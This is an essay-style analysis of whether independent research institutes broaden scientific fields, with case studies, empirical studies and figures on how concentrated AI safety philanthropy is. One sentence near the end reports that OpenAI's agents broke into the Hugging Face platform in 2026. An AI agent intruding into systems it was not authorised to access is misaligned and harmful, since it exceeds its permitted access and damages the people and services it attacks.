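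INET had critics on both sides. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, reports complaints that blaming the crisis on deregulation was nothing new and that INET overlooked regulators' failures. Student groups campaigning for more variety in economics objected that CORE still taught one main framework instead of comparing rival schools. A reform that mainstream departments will adopt is likely to attract this objection.

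The effect on research is much less clear. Economists published more about banks, debt and financial crises after 2008, but the crisis gave them reason to do so even without INET. Because the crisis affected the whole profession, a comparison group is hard to find. A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won INET grants with those who narrowly missed them, to see which group published more unconventional work and kept their jobs more often.

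The way economics departments award tenure probably limited what grants could achieve. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan showed in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (2020) that articles in five leading journals strongly predicted who got tenure at the top 35 American economics departments. INET had published an earlier version of the study. A grant can pay for a few years of unusual research, but a young economist still needs a department to value the results.

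INET changed part of what some universities teach. Its grants helped unconventional economists do more work, but there is too little evidence to say whether their approaches would have died out without the grants or grew after the grants ended. There is also no good evidence that INET changed what the leading journals accept.

### Physicists and economists at Santa Fe

The economics programme at the Santa Fe Institute also began with a financier's disappointment in standard economics. The American bank Citicorp lost heavily on loans to developing countries in the 1980s, and its chief executive, John Reed, thought the field had been little help. Reed paid for a meeting at Santa Fe in 1987. Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of modern economic theory, invited economists, and the physicist Philip Anderson invited natural scientists. Brian Arthur, an economist from Stanford, led the research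 programme that followed in 1988. The institute was small, of the kind later praised by J. Rogers Hollingsworth, who studied how institutions affect discovery.

Mainstream economists usually looked for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to act differently, and assumed that people's forecasts were right on average. The Santa Fe group wanted to study how people behave while they are still learning. In its best-known project, Arthur, the computer scientist John Holland and others built an artificial stock market in which the traders were small programs that kept revising their rules for predicting prices. Prices settled close to what standard theory predicted when the programs revised their rules slowly, but more frequent revision produced bubbles and crashes and made trading on past price patterns profitable, which showed how the theory might fail.

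Mainstream economics did accept another of Arthur's ideas, that early luck can decide which of two competing products wins. Suppose half of all buyers value product A three points more than product B, and the other half the reverse. Buyers arrive in random order, and each existing user of a product adds one point to its value for everyone. Once either product leads by four users, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival will buy it, so the lead can only grow. Chance decides which product reaches that lead first, which takes 16 purchases on average. Something similar could happen in research if tools, data and colleagues accumulate around whichever approach gets ahead first.

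Santa Fe deserves only part of the credit for this success. Arthur had developed the idea before the programme began, and economists elsewhere, including Paul David, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, had published related work by 1985. The idea was already spreading when the institute gave Arthur colleagues and a larger audience.

Simulated economies had less success. Researchers in several disciplines now build them, and the Bank of England has used one to study the housing market. But most of the large models that central banks rely on still solve for an equilibrium, and simulations remain uncommon in leading economics journals. Habit may be one reason. Another is that a simulation with many adjustable rules can reproduce almost any pattern, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules are right. The idea about early luck was easier to accept because economists could write it as a short set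 of equations and check it with methods they already used.

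## What do systematic studies measure?

People remember Perimeter, INET and Santa Fe partly because they produced results. To find out whether institutes usually widen a field, researchers would need a sample that includes failures and a comparison with fields where nobody founded an institute. Several studies of science do some of this, but most measure output, such as prizes, papers and citations, and none compares the range of topics in a field before and after an institute opened.

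Output and diversity can change separately. If every scientist in a field publishes twice as much on the same subjects as before, output doubles but the effective number of subjects stays the same.

### Where prizewinning discoveries happened

Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, used case studies of about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States to investigate why some made major biomedical discoveries and others did not. A discovery counted as major if it won a leading prize or came close, for instance by attracting ten Nobel nominations in any three years before 1940. For comparison, the project also examined laboratories and organisations with excellent reputations that rarely made breakthroughs.

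Only 28 of the 128 American organisations in the project made two or more major discoveries in the first half of the century (Heinze, Shapira and colleagues, 2009, *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*). Hollingsworth names six "national champions", none of them in Germany. Four were universities or parts of universities: Cambridge, Caltech, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, and the Johns Hopkins medical school. The other two, the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the Rockefeller Institute in New York, began as separate research institutes. Rockefeller, which later became a small university, made more major biomedical discoveries than any other organisation in the sample.

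The founders' scientific advisers wanted to attach the Rockefeller Institute to a university, but the Rockefeller family and their adviser Frederick Gates insisted on no formal link, so that scientists could do research full time. The institute had no academic departments, and because it did not have to teach a whole subject, it could ignore some fields and move quickly into others. Hollingsworth found that autonomy, flexibility and frequent conversation between disciplines helped organisations make discoveries, while large size, bureaucracy and sharp divisions between departments hurt them.

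One of the causes in this account is diversity, meaning the mix of disciplines inside a single organisation. Hollingsworth argues that a moderate mix helps and that "hyperdiversity" does harm. But he defines hyperdiversity as a mix so great that people can no longer communicate effectively, which almost rules out finding it useful. His definition of a major discovery also requires that scientists in many fields find it valuable, which favours organisations with broad interests. And the researchers identified the discoveries before describing the organisations, so they knew which organisations had succeeded when they judged leadership and culture.

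Based on these findings, Hollingsworth later proposed that American science agencies create more than two dozen small institutes that would be autonomous from universities but next door to them, as Mattmiller (2008) reports in *UW-Madison historian predicts the end of science ‘superpowers’*. The institutes would have little bureaucracy and no conventional departments, and his models for them were Rockefeller, the Salk Institute and Santa Fe. Being next door to universities would keep their researchers close to students and colleagues, an advantage that Hinton and the Olin-funded legal scholars got by staying at universities.

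All three models are survivors, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose donors set up 100 small, autonomous institutes, of which ten make a major discovery and 90 close, leaving few records. A historian who starts from the discoveries will find only the ten successes and may conclude that smallness and autonomy work, although 90% of these institutes failed. Hollingsworth's comparison group reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because he chose organisations with high reputations, and an institute that closed after five years rarely had time to earn one.

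Heinze and colleagues studied highly creative research without a comparison group. They asked experts in nanotechnology and human genetics to nominate such work, received more than 400 nominations from 185 people, and combined these with lists of prizewinners. They then studied 20 of the achievements through 44 interviews. Eleven of the 20 came from universities, four from industrial laboratories, and most of the rest from government laboratories or partnerships with them. The groups behind the achievements typically had six to eight members, including students, and often had stable funding and easy access to people with other technical skills.

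Heinze and colleagues judged small size highly influential in 15 of the 20 cases. But if three quarters of all groups in these fields were small, we would expect about 15 small groups in any set of 20, even a set that achieved nothing. An older survey they cite provides better evidence for small groups. It covered more than 1,200 research groups, good and bad, in six countries, and found that performance per person fell markedly once a group had more than about four to six members, especially in academic natural science.

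The interviews better show how long acceptance can take. One group leader worked on a single problem for about ten years before other researchers accepted that the result was new and useful. In another case, an experiment contradicted the established theory, and nine years passed before a collaborator found a theory that explained the result. An institute that had to show influence within three years would have failed in both cases.

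### Longer funding and riskier work

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, and it won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story to introduce their test of whether scientists take more risks when their funder tolerates failure.

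The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, funds selected scientists for about five years at a time and usually renews the award at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so they can change direction without asking permission. Scientists whose awards are not renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and ends if reviewers are disappointed. HHMI's investigators stay at their universities, so the study tests the effect of a type of funding, not of working at a separate institute.

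Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who depended mostly on NIH grants. MIT News describes another comparison with 92 scientists who held NIH awards for highly promising projects.

The investigators were already publishing more than the prizewinners before HHMI appointed them. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each scientist's probability *p* of becoming an investigator, using earlier papers, funding, age and other characteristics. In their preferred analysis, each investigator counts once, and each prizewinner gets the weight

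$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A prizewinner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, while one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person, so the comparison depends mostly on prizewinners who resembled HHMI investigators. The researchers dropped four investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prizewinners with almost no chance of appointment. They then compared how much each group changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups.

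| Outcome after appointment | HHMI investigators compared with prizewinners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than any of the scientist's earlier ones | 35% more |
| Overlap with the scientist's earlier keywords | About 10% lower |

The 35% rise in failures in the fourth row is close to the 39% rise in investigators' total papers, so roughly the same share of their papers failed as before. Azoulay and colleagues emphasize this row because a funder that merely picked better scientists should not also get more failures, but the growth in output weakens that argument. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from slightly different methods. The rise in the most successful papers, however, is much larger than the growth in output can explain.

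For three years after the appointments, the two groups produced about the same amount of highly cited work. The investigators moved ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after three would have concluded that the programme had no effect.

The study comes closer to measuring diversity than most, because it examines what the scientists worked on. Investigators used newer keywords than the prizewinners did, repeated fewer of their own earlier ones, and were cited in a wider range of journals. But scientists can move to new topics without making the field more diverse. If ten scientists leave ten different topics for the same new one, each will have newer keywords and little overlap with their earlier work, but the effective number of topics among them will have dropped from ten to one.

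Azoulay and colleagues also calculated how concentrated each scientist's keywords were, using the sum of squared shares that underlies the effective number. This measure did not clearly differ between the two groups in a simple comparison without the weights. HHMI's funding seems to have moved scientists to new topics more than it increased the number of topics each one studied.

Funding and selection are two other possible explanations. HHMI investigators had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The selection panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, although adventurous scientists cannot simply apply, because universities nominate the candidates.

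### What the institution adds and whom it picks

Selection bias affects almost every claim about a successful institute. An institute that hires brilliant people will produce brilliant work even if it does nothing to help them. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) tried to separate an institute's effect from the ability of the people it hires by following scientists who moved.

They collected more than 560,000 papers from 15 life science journals and studied American researchers who changed institutions once. They give the number of these movers as 25,845, although their introduction mentions only a little over 19,000. Their basic model is

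$$y_{ijt} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \tau_t + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the logarithm of scientist *i*'s output at institution *j* in year *t*. The term $\alpha_i$ is the part that stays with the scientist across jobs, $\gamma_j$ is the institution's effect, $\tau_t$ captures changes that affect everyone in a given year, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. Separating $\alpha_i$ from $\gamma_j$ is possible only because some scientists change institutions.

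After a move, scientists closed about 50–60% of the gap between the average output of their old and new institutions. Someone who moved to an institution where people produced 20% more would become about 10–12% more productive. Scientists' output had not been moving towards the new institution's level during the ten years before the move, which suggests that institutions were not simply hiring people whose output was already rising.

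The rest of the gap, at least 40%, exists because productive institutions attract productive people. Crediting the whole difference between a celebrated institute and an ordinary one to the institute's design would therefore overstate its effect, perhaps by nearly a factor of two. The estimate covers established institutions in one branch of science, and a new institute has no average output for newcomers to catch up with. But the estimate gives a rough idea of how large selection bias can be.

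The most productive 5% of the institution's researchers, with the laboratories and students around them, predict about two thirds of its effect, which may indicate what the institution provides. The size of the surrounding research community mattered little, since scientists who moved to cities with many other scientists gained no more than those who moved elsewhere. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to found an institute away from a field's main centres.

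Chandra and Xu recommend that funders who want the most research give money to the institutions whose scientists already produce the most. This recommendation follows from their results, but acting on it could make a field less diverse, because the same few institutions would choose more of the problems. The study's data cannot show what the field would lose.

Their measure of output also shows how strongly **citations favor popular subjects**. They weight each paper by its citations per year and the standing of its journal. A 2012 paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR gave each of its four credited authors the equivalent of 28.62 papers. The average author in the sample produces 0.39 a year, so the CRISPR paper equaled about 73 years of average output. The paper was exceptional, but it became so highly cited partly because thousands of other scientists began working on the same subject.

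An approach that a field has abandoned has the opposite problem. If only ten people work on it, few others have much reason to cite its papers, however good they are. Someone who judges the approach by citations could then take its neglect as evidence that it deserved neglect. Chandra and Xu got similar results without weighting papers by citations, so their main estimate does not depend on the weighting. A study of whether institutes keep unpopular ideas alive would be much more vulnerable to this bias.

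### Stars and newcomers

In 2019 Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published a direct study of who enters a field. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used the similarity between papers to map the small subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with the subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

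After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the affected subfields, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were especially likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars could have kept rivals out by controlling grants or editing journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they did not want to challenge a leader in the leader's own subfield. After the star's death, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's allies held influential positions.

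This is strong evidence about cause, since a premature death has little to do with whether a subfield was due for new ideas. It also tells us more about diversity than a count of prizes does, but it doesn't settle the question. New people who draw on different sources might widen a subfield's range of ideas or just replace one dominant approach with another.

The same event can look like a loss or a gain depending on whose work one counts. Chandra and Xu estimated that when a star moved to another institution, former co-authors' output fell by 30–80%, though the estimates are imprecise. A study of only those co-authors would find the loss but miss any newcomers who arrived afterwards. Similarly, the famous founder of an institute may make everyone there more productive while discouraging people outside it from trying something else. Neither study tested this, because neither looked at the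 founding of institutes.

### Making room for new fields

Universities can take up a new field by *layering*, which adds it to what they already do, or by *displacement*, which shrinks an existing field to make space. *Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields* (Jappe and Heinze, 2016) uses this distinction to study two breakthroughs of the 1980s: the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show individual atoms, and fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. Layering causes less conflict because nobody has to give anything up, but it requires new money or new posts.

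They compared state universities in Germany and the United States, leaving out private ones such as Stanford. A university counted as an early adopter if its scientists published at least five follow-up papers in the first five years.

| Breakthrough | US early adopters | German early adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning tunnelling microscope | 4 of 25 | 2 of 14 |
| Fullerenes | 6 of 40 | 0 of 21 |

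The totals are the universities that eventually took up each subject. Jappe and Heinze conclude that American scientists were well ahead, but for the microscope, 16% of the American universities and 14% of the German ones were among the earliest adopters, which is hardly a difference. The gap in fullerenes is larger, since none of the six earliest adopters was German, but that would happen about 7% of the time if the six were picked at random from the 61 universities. The later years support the conclusion better, because most universities that joined in the second five years were American, while most of the latecomers were German.

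Four detailed cases suggest an explanation. In the mid-1980s, professors, who could choose their own subjects, made up about 45% of scientific staff in the University of California system and 22% in Bavaria. Between 1980 and 2010, the number of professors rose from 5,155 to 8,552 in California, but only from 2,490 to 2,952 in Bavaria.

Wolfgang Heckl's career shows how a shortage of posts could slow a new field's entry into a university. He worked in Munich with Gerd Binnig, who had shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanning tunneling microscope, and won a prize for his own research. But the university's physics faculty was shrinking and had no professorship for him. In 1993 he took a post in crystallography instead, where senior colleagues thought the microscope had little to do with their subject.

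New money also brought risks at the University of California, Los Angeles. Four researchers there quickly became leaders in fullerene research, partly because two of them spent money before they had it, hoping early results would bring in grants. The collaboration broke up after about three years. One member left for a Swiss university that offered a larger permanent budget, and another accepted an offer from the Georgia Institute of Technology that let him pay off his debts.

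Jappe and Heinze measure how fast universities adopted two celebrated discoveries, not how diverse the universities became. If every physics department rushes into the same new field, each department renews itself, but physics as a whole may become more uniform. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, for example, missed the early years of fullerene research, then used a wave of retirements to appoint ten professors in related areas, partly at the expense of older subjects. Similarly, whether a new institute widens a field depends on whether its money is additional. If a grantmaker funds the institute by cutting other grants, it displaces old work, even though the result looks like growth.

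Growth in a field does not guarantee new ideas. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject had more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly. New papers were less likely to join that list or to draw attention away from older work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers facing too many papers cannot give unfamiliar ideas enough attention, so they rely on well-known work.

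This seems to conflict with the finding that growing universities took up new fields sooner. Both could be true, because new posts let a university hire people with new interests, while more papers across a whole field make each person's work harder to notice. An institute that opened in a crowded field might therefore produce different work without changing what others read.

This result may not apply to alignment. Large fields tend to be older, and an older field may have a stable list of classics because it has settled more questions. Chu and Evans also measured what people cite, which can stay the same while the range of work widens. And alignment is still small, whereas the largest subjects they examined publish tens of thousands of papers a year.

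### A study that would answer the question

A direct test would take fields in which someone founded an institute, find similar fields that did not get one, and measure the range of topics in both for several years before and after. If $N_{ft}$ is the effective number of topics in field *f* in year *t*, the simplest version is

$$\ln N_{ft} = a_f + b_t + \beta D_{ft} + e_{ft}$$

The term $a_f$ is each field's usual level of diversity, $b_t$ covers changes that affect all fields in a given year, and $e_{ft}$ is the unexplained remainder. $D_{ft}$ is 1 once the institute has opened and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the institute's effect. If the effective number rises from 4 to 5 (25%) in a field with a new institute and from 4 to 4.4 (10%) in the matched fields, the institute's effect is an increase of about 14% (1.25 ÷ 1.10 = 1.136).

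The matched fields should have similar sizes, funding and growth. Their diversity should also have been changing in a similar way before the institute opened, because donors may be drawn to fields that are already becoming more varied. In that case the institute would be credited with an increase that would have happened anyway.

Someone would also have to decide whose papers to count. Suppose a field publishes 80 papers a year on topic A and 20 on topic B, and a new institute then publishes ten on topic C, which nobody had studied. The table gives the effective number for the whole field and for everyone outside the institute.

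| Situation | A | B | C | Whole field | Outside the institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the institute opens | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| It brings in people from other fields | 80 | 20 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| It hires people who worked on A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| It hires people who worked on B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

In all three cases the field as a whole becomes more diverse, but nobody outside the institute takes up topic C. In the last case the institute has also taken half the people from an existing minority, leaving everyone else more concentrated on topic A than before. A study that measured diversity only across the whole field couldn't distinguish an institute that added a topic from one that changed other people's minds. It would also need to measure diversity outside the institute and track whether anyone there takes up topic C.

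To avoid survivorship bias, researchers should list institutes when donors announce them and keep following their fields even if the institutes close. They should fix the list of topics in advance and ask people from outside the field to check it, since insiders may overlook an assumption they all share. The results on HHMI suggest waiting at least five years, and the interviews by Heinze and colleagues suggest ten.

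Even a good comparison between fields with and without an institute would not separate the effect of money from the effect of independence. A study should therefore include a third group of fields that receives the same amount of money through existing universities. If diversity in that group increased as much as in the fields with institutes, the case for separate institutes would be weak.

Hollingsworth's two dozen institutes could have provided such a study. A government founding them could have listed 48 suitable fields and chosen 24 by lottery. By a standard calculation, that would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. One standard deviation here is the typical amount by which fields differ in how much their diversity changes. With eight fields in each of three groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations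 or more. Even with 48 fields, it could easily miss a modest benefit, so it might not settle the question.

Without a lottery to decide which fields get institutes, the next best comparison is between fields that got one and fields that nearly did. Donors sometimes withdraw after choosing a field and a director, and those fields should resemble the ones that were funded. Alignment is harder to study this way because it is a single field where several institutes opened within a few years of each other. Researchers could still compare the topics a new institute took up with those it seriously considered and rejected, if it kept a record of both.

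## Does separate money make an institute independent?

Separate funding can free an institute from a university or a frontier lab, but it can also make the institute dependent on its funder. A funder can shape a research agenda without giving orders. In AI safety, one grantmaker supplied nearly three quarters of the philanthropic funding that a recent guide lists for 2025, so many legally separate organisations depend on the judgement of the same few people.

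### Steering without orders

The simplest way to steer a field is to choose whom to fund. A funder can shift research away from proving theorems, without telling anyone to stop, by supporting only groups that study the internals of current models. Outsiders often can't apply for funding. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's grantmakers, the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. Coefficient Giving has some open calls but finds most of its grants through its own research. Someone with an unusual idea may therefore have to wait for a grantmaker to notice it.

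An institute's independence also depends on when its grants come up for renewal. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a grant of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants are large, but riskier work may take five years or more to produce results, as the study of Howard Hughes investigators suggested. An institute with a two-year grant has to show results well before then, and the safest ones to aim for are the kind its funder already values.

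A funder can also withdraw support for reasons unrelated to results. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, withdrew a recommended grant because it considered some of the recipient's public statements contrary to the fund's values. SFF may have had good reason, but its decision may make other grantees more cautious about what they say in public.

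Applicants' guesses about what a funder wants can narrow a field before the funder has chosen anyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes Tallinn's priorities, which saves everyone time but shows applicants what to emphasise. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers would prefer to work on an unusual approach, and half of those 20 rewrite their proposals to look more familiar. The funder sees ten unusual proposals. Even if it picked the winners by lottery, the unusual approach would get about 10% of the grants instead of 20%, and the funder might conclude that few people wanted to work on it.

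Most of the evidence on whether funders steer research is about industry funding. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues, which covered 36 studies. In 19 of them, companies tended to favour questions about things they could sell. Food companies, for example, usually paid for research on single nutrients, which they can advertise in a product, rather than on whole diets. Seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies in these industries had promoted research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. They spread these agendas through conferences and committees that included outside researchers. The other ten studies asked researchers about their experiences. Industry funding was associated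 with a shift towards applied, commercial work. Researchers disagreed about how much say industry should have, and their views tended to vary with whether they accepted its money.

Comparing topics by sponsor cannot show that money changed anyone's plans, because companies may pick people who already study the topics those companies favour. This hardly matters for the balance of a field, since the favoured topics grow either way. Findings on the size of the effect also differ. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites some studies that found commercial ties had skewed university research and others that found no significant skew. It adds that surveys can miss influences researchers are unaware of.

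These findings apply more directly to money from AI companies than to money from charitable foundations, which have no product to sell. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have helped pay for a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But any large funder can influence a field by choosing whom to support, even if it has no commercial motive.

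### A model with one funder

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, researchers choose their own projects. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a central funder that decides which projects go ahead. The simulation uses a map on which each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of the result. Scientists hold grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, its result adds to the field's total, and the scientist applies to work on the best neighbouring project. Newcomers propose projects at random places on the map. The funder can support about a fifth of the candidates.

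Avin compares several ways to choose:

- **Peer review** funds the best proposals that reviewers can judge, which are those within two squares of a past or present project.
- **A lottery** funds proposals at random.
- **Triage** divides the money equally between the best proposals reviewers can judge and a lottery among those too unfamiliar to judge.
- **Automatic renewal** keeps funding the original scientists and admits no newcomers.

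The map changes as research proceeds. Repeating a finished project is worth nothing, and a major discovery makes similar projects less valuable while opening a new area somewhere else. On large maps, the lottery and triage had produced more valuable results than peer review after 50 simulated years. Peer review kept renewing funding for people in familiar areas, and reviewers couldn't see the new areas until somebody had worked near them.

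The result depends on how well reviewers can judge unfamiliar work. On a map of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three squares away. Triage still had an advantage when they could see four or five. Avin thinks such limited vision is realistic, citing a study in which reviewers' scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

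Some of the model's assumptions favour exploration. New areas can appear far from existing work, and all scientists are equally able, so experience makes no difference. Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model, and says the results do not extend to funders that choose people instead of projects. That limits how far the model applies to alignment, where many large grants support whole organisations.

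*Mavericks and Lotteries* describes funding lotteries that the Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation have used to encourage novel ideas. Another option is to give every scientist a small, steady income. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding*, extends Avin's model to compare this with lotteries, and notes that steady funding should suit long-term research better.

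Avin's model also suggests that exploration depends on how funders choose proposals, not only on how many funders there are. Ten funders that pooled their knowledge and all backed the best of the proposals they could judge would behave much like a single funder. One funder that set aside half its money for proposals it could not judge would explore more than all ten.

### How concentrated is the money?

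The effective number, used earlier for research topics, also applies to funders. The table uses the amounts in Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
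| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |
| **Effective number of funders** | **1.85** | **3.03** |

In 2025 the money was more concentrated than if two equal funders had provided it all. The 2026 figures show less concentration, but they are partly forecasts. The weakest forecast is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the foundation, the effective number of funders for 2026 falls to 2.4.

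Manifund also warns that some money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, while its public database omits some AI grants, so the true amount could be higher or lower. The totals cover policy and training as well as alignment research, but exclude what frontier labs spend on their own safety teams, so they show only how concentrated philanthropic funding is.

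Some funders listed separately in the table also share a donor. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, lists about $5 million from him for the first round of the new platform of that name, on which several funders share applications and advisers. Counting this money with Coefficient's lowers the effective number for 2026 from 3.03 to about 2.9.

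Funders can also share advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had one funder but twelve people recommending grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Two of the twelve, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons. One funder who consults twelve people with different views may support a wider range of work than several funders who all consult the same person.

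### One funder, many founders

Coefficient spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is also trying to create organisations to receive the money. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment institute.

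In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. The funder lists initiatives it would like to see and offers a bounty for referring successful founders. It also has talent scouts and holds pitch days with partners. Funding starts at $200,000 to $2 million for an early idea and can exceed $200 million for an established organisation.

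If Tailwind produced 20 institutes of equal size, the field would gain 20 legal entities, each with its own leaders and staff. But if Coefficient paid for all of them, their effective number of funders would be one. The published list may also influence founders the way a funder's stated priorities influence applicants. A founder with a different idea can still propose it, but probably has to do more persuading.

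Coefficient Giving has a reasonable defence. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets. He warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Coefficient's grants support work with different assumptions. Redwood's control work assumes that models may be untrustworthy, while a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will help start an institute encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a mentoring programme that now takes around 100 people at a time.

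Coefficient Giving also moves quickly. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This can help an odd idea that a committee would have rejected, but it also makes the decision depend heavily on two people's judgement. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is grantmakers' time. A grantmaker who is short of time has a reason to give $20 million to one familiar group instead of $1 million each to 20 unfamiliar ones.

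Coefficient also works with other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient offers free advice to people who want to give away large amounts, and quotes Tuna as saying she had always wanted to build a resource for many donors. More donors would make institutes less vulnerable to one couple changing their minds. But if the new donors all follow Coefficient's advice, the field won't gain independent judgements about how to spend the money.

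### Money from the companies under study

Many of the new donors will probably have made their money from AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that planned stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to about $40 billion, though much of it would go to causes unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion in new giving over several years.

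Money from AI IPOs could free institutes from Coefficient but tie them to the companies they study. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the attack. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) uses this case to argue that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

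That could happen without any pressure from a donor. Suppose someone holds $100 million of shares in an AI company and gives an institute 10% of the shares' value each year, starting with $10 million. If the institute then publishes a finding that cuts the share price by 20%, the donor loses $20 million and the next gift falls to $8 million.

Few research papers move share prices, and a donor who has sold their shares no longer has this conflict of interest. A general fall in AI valuations is probably the greater danger, because it would hit many donors at once. An institute with five funders could lose all of them if their fortunes depended on the same two companies.

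Some grantmakers have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work could affect. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The OpenAI Foundation has a more obvious conflict because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

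### When the only patron leaves

A patron can leave researchers almost entirely free for decades and still close their institute. The drug company Roche founded the Basel Institute for Immunology in Switzerland in 1968. It gave the institute $24 million a year with no restrictions, according to Bionity's online encyclopedia entry *Basel institute for immunology*. The institute was small and had little hierarchy. Its last director, Fritz Melchers, recalled in an interview with Neumann (*Wir waren frei und sollten auch frei bleiben*) that it had about 50 scientists, 50 technical posts and 20 doctoral students. He praised Roche's owners for leaving the researchers free.

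The Basel Institute was also very successful. Melchers (2012), in *The Basel Institute for Immunology*, counts almost 450 scientific members and more than 3,200 papers over its lifetime. Three Nobel laureates worked there, according to the Max Planck Institute for Infection Biology's *Obituary for Fritz Melchers*.

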